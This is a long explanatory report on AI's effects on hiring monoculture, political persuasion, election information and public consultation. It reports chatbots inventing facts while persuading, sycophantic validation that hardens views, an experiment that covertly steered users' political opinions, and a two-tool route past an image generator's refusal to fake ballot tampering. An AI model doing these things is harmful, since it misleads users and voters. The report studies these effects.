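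Three rejections affect an applicant the same way whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the employers all use the same model and one of its quirks counts against her, one of them can switch to another model. If her CV is hard for every model to judge, switching won't help, and a person has to read it or ask her for more information.

### Feedback

A model's output can affect the data that later models learn from. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) found that models give a narrower range of answers than their training data contains. For example, a model may write only favourable reviews of a book that divided readers. If people post those reviews, the next model will learn from fewer hostile ones, and readers may soften their own.

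*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that models lose more variety when they train on AI-generated text, and that people who use models become more alike. The extreme case of the first effect is "model collapse", which *Culture in the Code* (2026) describes. Shumailov and colleagues produced it by repeatedly training models on AI output until the models lost much of the variety in the original data. A provider that keeps adding new human writing to its training data would not reproduce those conditions. The claim that the two effects reinforce each other across society is still an inference.

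Some narrowing is useful or trivial. Wu and colleagues note that models write efficient code more often than their training data would suggest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI assistants had made the style of code in programming contests more uniform, while approaches to the problems stayed diverse. The number 42 became much more common as a starting value for random-number generators, where almost any number would do.

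Feedback is more worrying when a model decides who gets a chance. An employer learns how good its recruits are but nothing about the people it rejected, so it gets no evidence that a rejection was wrong. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They simulated people choosing between two options of unknown quality, each person taking whichever had the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, an unlucky start could make them all abandon the better option for good. Pooling the results of groups that had kept separate records identified the better option more often. Real platforms reduce the problem by deliberately showing people some options whose quality is less certain.

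### The case for a shared model

Hedden and Raghavan still think monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose, and their main argument weakens the example of the three employers. That example assumes a fixed pass mark, so the number of people hired depends on whether the employers make the same mistakes. Real employers have posts to fill, so if their first choices go elsewhere, they make offers to people further down the list. With 1,000 applicants and 700 posts, 300 people end up without a job whether or not the employers share a model, although sharing one may change which 300.

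Sharing a model can even help some applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms. Applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when all the firms used one model, because those it ranked highest had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances under the shared model, compared with about a sevenfold increase when firms ranked people at random. A shared model thus reduced the advantage of having time to apply everywhere. But among the markets that used language models, firms were worst at hiring the best applicants in the one where they all shared a single model.

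The argument about a fixed number of posts depends on scarcity. Correct doses are not scarce, so when a shared model gets one patient's dose wrong, no other patient gains. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice, where shared errors could be especially serious, to future research.

The comparison with human judgement applies more widely. People share errors too, and Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. Suppose human recruiters at three firms each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants and share a judgement 40% of the time. Then 13.6% of good applicants would be rejected by all three. A single model with a 10% error rate would reject fewer of them everywhere and be more accurate at each firm. But if the recruiters erred independently 20% of the time, only 0.8% of good applicants would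 be rejected by all three, and a shared model would need an error rate of 0.8% to match that.

One system could also pool many judgements. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a shared ranking that averaged every firm's estimates chose better candidates than the firms did separately. But the simulated firms made independent errors, and the Colombian test suggests that pooling real models helps much less. Competition may also limit the damage, since a firm profits from finding good people whom its rivals' model overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a hiring market of this kind and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. Welfare in these models usually means the total value of the people hired, so it captures little of the effect on those left out.

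### Whether institutions adapt in time

Institutions can also change how they work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. The essay announces a new research organisation and sets out its outlook, so its claims are positions to test more than findings.

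If they are right, slow change protects an institution that controls its own use of AI. A hospital that introduces a model one ward at a time may discover a fault before it reaches every patient. But a transport office can't control whether the residents who write to it use chatbots. They can start tonight, while the office may need a new budget, more staff or a change in the law before it can handle their letters differently. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry about this difference in speed.

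Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks, and treat alignment as only one defence among several. The three employers could add a modest amount of resilience by having someone read a random sample of the applications the model rejected and interview the promising candidates. Some good applicants would get a second chance, and the employers would learn something about the people the model rejects.

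## How conversations with AI change political beliefs and actions

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Many experiments have shown that a single conversation with a chatbot can change someone's political opinion. It is much less clear how many opinions chatbots change in ordinary use, when people mostly ask about other things.

### What a persuasion experiment measures

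Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for a higher minimum wage. They ask 1,000 people to rate their support from 0 to 100. They choose 500 at random to discuss the subject with a chatbot that argues for the increase, while the other 500 chat about something unrelated, such as autumn. Everyone then rates their support again. If the first group averages 58 and the second 50, the treatment effect is 8 percentage points.

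Randomly assigning people to a chatbot should make the two groups alike on average in age, party and everything else. The second group is necessary because ratings can change without any persuasion, for example if people think harder the second time they give them.

An effect of 8 points is an average, so everyone may have moved a little, or a tenth of people may have moved 80 points. The effect doesn't mean that 8% of people changed their vote, since someone who moves from 20 to 28 still opposes the increase. Researchers also measured it in people who had the conversation because they were paid to.

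### Policies and candidates

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these experiments. They paid 76,977 UK adults to talk with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the chatbots moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

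Conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States. The British experiments were far larger, which may explain why the results differ.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversations with AI change support for candidates in real elections. In the US part of the study, more than 2,000 adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, then talked with a model that argued for one of them (Scientific American, *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, according to Science in Poland, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 2 points toward Trump. In Canada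 and Poland, voters who had supported a rival candidate moved by up to 10 points. The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one in ten respondents in those countries changed who they intended to vote for.

The largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Americans had probably already heard most of the arguments about Trump, but few about psychedelics. That would fit the study's finding that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. For many participants, the effect lasted at least a month.

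### AI against expert persuaders

A campaign could also hire people to argue for it, so it matters whether AI is more persuasive than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policy questions. The effects below are relative to a control group that chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

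| Persuader | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The researchers gave the human debaters considerable help. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them also received coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Coaching made them use more facts, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

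The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI may not have the same advantage over canvassers who speak to people at their front door, because the canvassers in the study had to type.

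When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### From opinions to actions

People who change their minds don't always act differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to consider signing real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. People counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and clicked to sign. After talking to a persuasive AI for about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the comparison group in the first study, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. They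 also gave slightly more money to the organisation behind the petition.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, which is close to zero. In the second study, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a mixture of techniques that included asking people to plan when they would act.

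One explanation is that the chatbot persuaded some people and mobilised others. It changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did. A campaign may therefore find AI useful for mobilising its supporters even if it converts nobody. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and participants who had just spent seven minutes on the subject, with the form one click away, were unusually easy to mobilise.

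Conversations with AI had a similar effect on charitable giving. In the last of the expert experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave about 21p more than the comparison group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more. About four and a half months later, neither group's donations differed detectably from the comparison group's.

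### Why facts persuade, including false ones

In the 2025 experiments, chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those given only the basic instruction.

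Post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text, affected persuasiveness more than size did. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, while Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add 3.2. They also had a second model choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly equal to an older version of GPT-4o. Restrictions on the largest providers would not stop someone from using this method with a freely available model.

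Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, even when the model was given a participant's age, gender, party and initial opinion. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) likewise found that tailored messages from GPT-4 were no more persuasive in aggregate than generic ones. These experiments did not test an assistant that remembers months of someone's conversations, which has far more information about that person.

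The more persuasive the AI was, the less accurate its claims tended to be. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of all claims were accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts, compared with 78% when they gave it other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those claims were wrong. Lin and colleagues also found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

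The false claims don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, told Scientific American that a chatbot which keeps adding claims runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing others. In the comparison with experts, people were about as likely to feel that their partner had lied when few of the partner's claims were false as when many were.

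The same ability can correct false beliefs. In a review of nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary (cited in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to below about two thirds of it. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on which side someone has told the model to argue.

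### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers arranged a conversation about a political subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla instead built a service similar to ChatGPT and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the main experiment, which ran for eight weeks from August 2026.

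For 1,422 of the users, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other users had the same service without that instruction. At the end, 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, much as in the earlier experiments.

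Eight weeks of covert argument by the chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. People in the covert group were about 1 percentage point more likely to take the side the chatbot had argued when asked about a payment of $1,500 a month, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was 21 points after the open conversation.

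The chatbot was capable of shifting opinion more than it did in the field. In a separate survey experiment, the two models behind the service moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in full conversations about it. In the field, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and by the fifth week it had mentioned it to just a third of the group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the group.

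The rarity of arguments explains only part of the gap. Among people who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Attention probably explains some of the rest, because a person planning a budget reads a remark about basic income in passing, whereas a paid participant discusses nothing else for several minutes. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

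There was no sign that repetition made up for this. The third of users whose habits created the most openings for arguments received more than twice as many as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. Weekly surveys also showed no cumulative effect.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument in the last day, the estimated effect of receiving one rose to 0.14. That comparison is weaker because people's own behaviour determined who was in the group, but it is consistent with other experiments in which the effects faded.

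Competing messages are another factor. Participants in the survey experiments hear only one side, but over eight weeks people also read the news, talk to their families and hear from the other side. Velez and colleagues did not measure this influence separately, but they expect even smaller effects in a prominent election, where opinions are firmer.

The field experiment could overstate how much chatbots change people's opinions, because the researchers chose a subject on which Americans' opinions should be easy to change and paid people to use the chatbot. It could also understate the effect, because they used only one restrained instruction, did not train the models to persuade, and studied people who knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

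A provider that pushed harder might be more persuasive but would risk losing business, because even this mild treatment made people rate the service as more biased and less worth recommending. Auditors could also notice if a chatbot suddenly answered the same questions differently. The experiment is therefore good evidence about a company that secretly slips arguments into everyday conversations, which regulators might classify as harmful manipulation. It is weaker evidence about a campaign that openly runs a persuasive chatbot, or about voters who ask a chatbot whom to support.

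### From one conversation to a whole electorate

The effect of chatbots on average public opinion depends on how many people consult them. A rough estimate of the effect is the share of adults who consult a chatbot about an election times the average change in their opinions. If 8% do so and each moves 3 points in the same direction, average opinion across all adults shifts by 0.08 × 3 = 0.24 points. If half the effect fades before polling day, 0.12 points remain.

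The assumption that everyone moves the same way matters most. If half the conversations push left and half push right, the total is near zero. If the split is 60 to 40, the original 0.24 falls to about 0.05. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average, so the pushes would not balance exactly. But testing a model's answers for political lean doesn't measure how far the model moves its users, and models from different providers lean differently.

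People can move along an opinion scale without changing their vote. If 3 in every 100 of those chatbot users switched from one of two candidates to the other, and they voted at the same rate as everyone else, 0.24% of voters would switch. Because one candidate loses what the other gains, the gap between them would change by 0.48 percentage points, enough to change the result of only a very close election.

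Estimates of how many people discuss politics with AI, and of how much this changes their opinions, could be too high or too low. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%. The share of people who ever ask is higher, because one person has many conversations, and it may grow. People who raise politics tend to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

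### Writing with an opinionated assistant

AI products may change people's politics even though most providers presumably don't intend it. When a person writes with an AI assistant that completes sentences, some of the opinions in the text come from the assistant. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant was biased toward one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

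*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' opinions on subjects such as the death penalty also moved towards the AI assistant's. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent this.

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that a biased assistant can influence its user. But the researchers built in the bias, and ordinary assistants are presumably less one-sided. Still, *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any assistant has to choose which arguments and examples to suggest. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a biased model could sway a whole population. This extrapolates from individual writers and depends on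 the same assumption about direction as the electorate estimate.

Unmodified models can also change how a writer comes across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then produced a version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. But readers who didn't know which was which rated the writers as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and 7.8 points more confident based on the AI versions.

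Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warnings didn't make them edit more. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. Röttger and colleagues reduced the distortion by training a system to select less distorted drafts, but writers then accepted fewer of them. If many people post paragraphs distorted in this way, readers may think the public is more divided than it is. This wider effect is an inference, because the experiments measured how readers saw individual writers.

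### Flattery

Chatbots often agree with their users, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. In a study of personal advice, chatbots were on average 49% more likely than humans to affirm a person's existing view, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on politics in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants gave their opinion on a subject such as gun control. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their beliefs or one told to challenge them. The validating chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and increased their confidence, and people enjoyed being validated.

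Some evidence suggests that a chatbot can make people more confident in what they already believe without being instructed to. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An unmodified chatbot behaved just like one told to supply examples that fitted the user's guess, and people became more confident in their guesses. This result may not carry over to politics, because people may care more about being right about gun control than about a number puzzle.

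Chatbots that flatter users by reinforcing their political views would barely change the electorate estimate. Suppose they move left-wing users 3 points further left and right-wing users 3 points further right. With equal numbers on each side, average opinion stays the same, but the two groups end up 6 points further apart. The experiments support the effect on individuals, but it is still a conjecture that chatbots are already polarising whole countries this way.

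Providers could also build chatbots that challenge users' partisan expectations. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), US Democrats and Republicans talked to chatbots that represented either their own party or the other one. Polarisation fell when their own party's chatbot disagreed with them or the other party's chatbot agreed with them. However, people seem to prefer chatbots that flatter them.

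### A narrower range of arguments

Models tend to give a narrow range of answers, which could make public debate less varied even if nobody changes their mind. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that wide use of a few commercial models makes it harder for other viewpoints to develop.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, looked for this narrowing in essays. They gave five leading models the questions from 195 New York Times debates, in which invited writers had each answered the same question. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar, while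 others wrote about religious purification or the history of soap advertising.

The models' essays also took a strong position less often than the human ones (63.4% versus 76.1%). This is compatible with AI making individual writers seem more extreme, because the models had no writer's opinion to work from in these essays.

These comparisons cover only texts, so any narrowing of real debate is an inference. The human essays also set a high standard for variety, because editors who invite several people to discuss a question presumably look for people who will disagree. Ordinary letters to a newspaper might repeat each other much more. People who write with AI can also supply their own argument or ask for unusual ones.

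Telling the models to make their essays as different as possible helped somewhat, but a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that the human writers had made. All five models together produced 98% of the arguments that several writers shared, but 68% of those that only one writer had made.

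## Cheap text and costly checking in elections and public consultation

A false text can do damage without persuading anyone, because somebody may still have to check it. AI has made plausible text, images and voices very easy to produce, but it has done much less to make them easy to check. For example, a forger only has to generate a picture of ballots in a skip, but a journalist who wants to know whether it is real has to telephone the election office, find out who took the photograph and perhaps visit the place.

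Suppose a false local news story used to take four hours to write and three hours to check. Each hour of writing then created 45 minutes of checking. If AI cuts the writing to five minutes and the checking to two hours, each hour of writing creates 24 hours of checking. The checkers fall much further behind even though they work faster. Most of them work for newspapers, election offices and government agencies, which can rarely hire more staff at short notice.

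OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The editors evidently did not establish who the reporters were. OpenAI could stop the operation because the operatives used its product. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider would have had a record of their activity.

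### How many voters asked a chatbot

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 U.S. adults in mid-October 2026, 8% said they were using an AI chatbot to find information about the November midterm elections, according to Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that the share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of those using chatbots this way, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere, 40% wanted help choosing a candidate, and 40% wanted practical information such as where to vote.

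The 8% probably understates how many people saw AI answers about the election. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the US nonprofit States United, cites a Pew finding that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above their search results. Someone who searches for a registration deadline may read an AI answer without considering themselves a chatbot user. Estimates also vary with the poll question. In May, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026).

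Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined queries to Grok and ChatGPT and found far more factual political questions than requests for a judgement, such as whom to vote for (summarised in Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). For most of these voters, a wrong answer is therefore a more likely problem than a persuasive one.

### How accurate the answers were

Chatbots have become much better at answering questions about voting. In early 2024, experts tested five leading models for *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. In a more recent audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, reported by Bode and Groome, accuracy was mostly about 92% to 95% on questions about when, where and how to vote, and who may do so. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English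 or Chinese.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) report a harsher result in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. Only 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones were accurate and complete.

Much of the gap between the two studies probably arises because De la Fuente and colleagues required answers to be complete. They marked down a correct answer if it left out a detail, such as a deadline, that someone could lose her vote by not knowing. Only 12% of their English answers and 18% of their Spanish ones were outdated or wrong. They also chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, where models were most likely to fail, and asked each question only once. The Spanish answers did worse mostly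 because they left more out. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models answered fully 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish.

States United also found that correct answers were not always useful. On a set of questions about three states, error rates for ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries fell from 7% or 8% in autumn 2025 to zero in early 2026. But ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of its answers, and it left out candidates in 89% of its answers about who was running for governor.

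Nearly every model made some of the same mistakes. Arizona voters whose signature doesn't match the one on file can correct the problem after election day, and for the 2026 elections they had five calendar days to do so. De la Fuente and colleagues found that five of the six models gave an older limit of five business days. The election was on a Tuesday, so a voter who believed them would have thought the deadline was the following Tuesday instead of Sunday. A second chatbot would probably have given her the same wrong answer. The researchers suspect that up-to-date information was hard for any model to find, in which case the cause of the shared error would lie outside the models.

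By a rough calculation, about 0.4% of adults received bad information. This assumes that 40% of the 8% asked a practical question (3.2% of adults), that each asked only one, and that 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong. With an error rate of 5%, at the favourable end of Greene's range, the figure would be under 0.2%. Many of these people would have noticed the mistake or weren't going to vote, and some would have got equally bad information from a neighbour. Such errors could still matter in a close local race, particularly if they affect Spanish speakers more often.

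Providers can reduce errors by having the model write less, but this also gives voters less guidance. During the States United study, Google replaced many of its written election summaries with lists of links. Before the change, 56% of the summaries mentioned an official state site. Afterwards, no response recommended one, and voters had to decide for themselves which of nearly ten links to trust. This is presumably hardest for people who read English poorly or know little about how elections work.

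### Conspiracy theories and forged images

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested how six chatbots handled false claims, such as those about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Its researchers posed as people who believed the claims and pushed back when the chatbots disagreed. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that all six consistently refused to endorse the claims. De la Fuente and colleagues similarly found that models refuted leading questions about 90% of the time in both languages.

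The chatbots' details were less reliable than their overall verdicts. Half of the chatbot answers in the Brennan Center study contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Norden attributes many of the broken links to the federal government taking down pages that the chatbots cited. The models also had an advantage with old theories because journalists had already checked them. In the other study, five of the six models failed to refute a vaguer claim about people collecting other voters' ballots in North Carolina. A model would have no fact-checks to draw on for a new rumour about one polling station, though Norden expects most new rumours to repeat familiar themes.

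Safeguards on images were much weaker. According to Ahmed, every tool the Brennan Center tried produced convincing fakes, including a federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible and a picture of an invented raid on people registering voters. Some safeguards failed only when two tools were used together, so testing either tool alone might have missed the problem. When the researchers asked the image generator Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. They then gave that picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to replace the mail with ballots, and it did.

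Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated the tests on six image generators in October and found that only one company had clearly improved (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*). ChatGPT had switched to cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

The chatbots were also poor at recognising fakes, even ones they had made themselves. This is a serious weakness because 71% of the people who consult chatbots about an election want to check something. A California law in force since August 2026 requires AI-generated images to carry digital labels, but Ahmed (2026) points out in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots don't look for them. Norden told Hendrix that one company's label need not be readable by another's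 tool. Gemini was the exception in his team's tests after the law took effect. It read the labels, did better as a result and drew more cautious conclusions.

Labels would be more useful if every tool could read them, but they would still show only how someone made an image, not whether it misleads. If a volunteer uses AI to brighten a genuine photograph of a long queue at a polling station, the label could lead people to dismiss it as fake. A forged image might also seem more credible because the forger's software added no label.

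### From one robocall to many accounts

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice urged them not to vote. A New Orleans street magician made the recording, which he said took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The consultant who hired him later faced a $6 million fine. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it during that year's campaign.

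*Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Schroeder and colleagues that identifies "malicious AI swarms" as an emerging threat. A swarm is a large group of AI-run accounts that coordinate with each other, and it would be much harder to trace than a telephone call. Operators of fake accounts used to need either many writers or a lot of copied text, which is easy to spot. Now they need neither, because AI can give each account its own history, interests and way of writing.

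Swarms could be better at faking majority support than at changing minds by argument, given how little eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot achieved. People follow norms partly because of what they believe others do and think, so a few thousand convincing accounts might make a fringe opinion look ordinary. This is a prediction, and the Iranian operation, with its seven invented reporters, was much smaller.

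### Results and trust

There is little sign that AI changed the result of the 2024 US election. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* concludes that the worst predictions, including large AI-assisted disinformation campaigns and attacks on election infrastructure, did not come true. PolitiFact found that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the final weeks, including the claim that immigrants were eating pets. People could spread both stories without technical help. The tests around the 2026 midterms examined chatbots' output rather than how people voted, so they cannot show whether AI affected a result that year.

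Trust in elections could fall even if no result changes. The Brennan Center argues that this is already happening, as forged recordings and images make it harder to know what is real. In survey data that Bode and Groome describe, election officials' main concerns were the accuracy of AI-generated election content and its effect on public trust.

However, an official's worry does not measure public trust, and AI is only one of several possible causes of any decline in trust. Norden points out that the president repeats falsehoods about elections and that the subject became highly political after 2020. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who saw different amounts of synthetic content, which is difficult because nobody can reliably identify it.

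The burden on election offices is easier to see. They have to answer rumours and keep their websites accurate enough for chatbots to read, and some have to arrange security. Norden told Hendrix that around 30% of election officials in the Brennan Center's polls have experienced threats, abuse or harassment. He also said the federal government had withdrawn much of the training and free security help it used to offer them. AI did not cause either problem, but the offices now have less capacity to deal with the problems it adds.

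### When every letter is lawful

Public consultations can fail in the same way without any forgery. When a town asks residents about a plan, officials are supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count the letters. In practice, the effort behind the letters also conveys information, as it does with academic references. Many letters suggest that many people care, and a long, well-organised letter suggests that its writer has studied the plan.

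Suppose a plan affects 1,000 residents, and 20% of them write to the planning office if they are seriously worried, but only 1% if they are mildly annoyed. The office receives 200 letters in the first case and 10 in the second, so it can easily tell them apart. Now suppose chatbots cut the time it takes to write a letter to a minute, and the shares rise to 30% and 15%. The office then receives either 300 letters or 150. An official who remembers the old pattern will take 150 letters as a sign of serious worry, when the residents are only mildly annoyed.

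Every letter in this example comes from a real resident who agrees with it, and nobody has lied or broken a rule. The official could adjust her expectations if she knew how many people write with AI, but that share is rising and probably differs between neighbourhoods. A well-organised group can also encourage its members to send individually worded letters, which look more spontaneous than the identical postcards that campaigns used to hand out.

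There is a good argument that making letters easier to write improves consultations. The effort people put into letters reflected their spare time and education as well as their concern. A night-shift worker or a recent immigrant may care deeply about a bus route but never have managed to write two clear pages about it. If AI helps such people take part, officials learn about concerns they used to miss. That benefit would outweigh the loss of effort as a sign of concern, provided the office can still read what arrives.

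### The queue

A modest increase in submissions does harm mainly where an office is already near its limit. For example, an office that can read 500 submissions a day keeps up if it receives 450. If submissions rise by 20%, to 540, it falls behind by 40 a day and has 2,400 unread after 60 working days. An office that started at 400 a day would receive 480 after the same rise and still keep up.

If a consultation has a closing date, the staff could clear 2,400 unread letters in about five days once the letters stop. The problem is worse for objections to building plans, complaints and requests for records, because they keep arriving. The backlog then grows until the office hires more people, reads faster or leaves some of them unread.

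Reading faster is the least visible of these. If ten people each work eight hours, they can spend about 9.6 minutes on each of 500 submissions, or 8.9 minutes on each of 540, a difference hardly anyone would notice. But if AI raised the number to 4,500, they would have about one minute for each. The office could still truthfully announce that it had considered every submission, although nobody had read them carefully.

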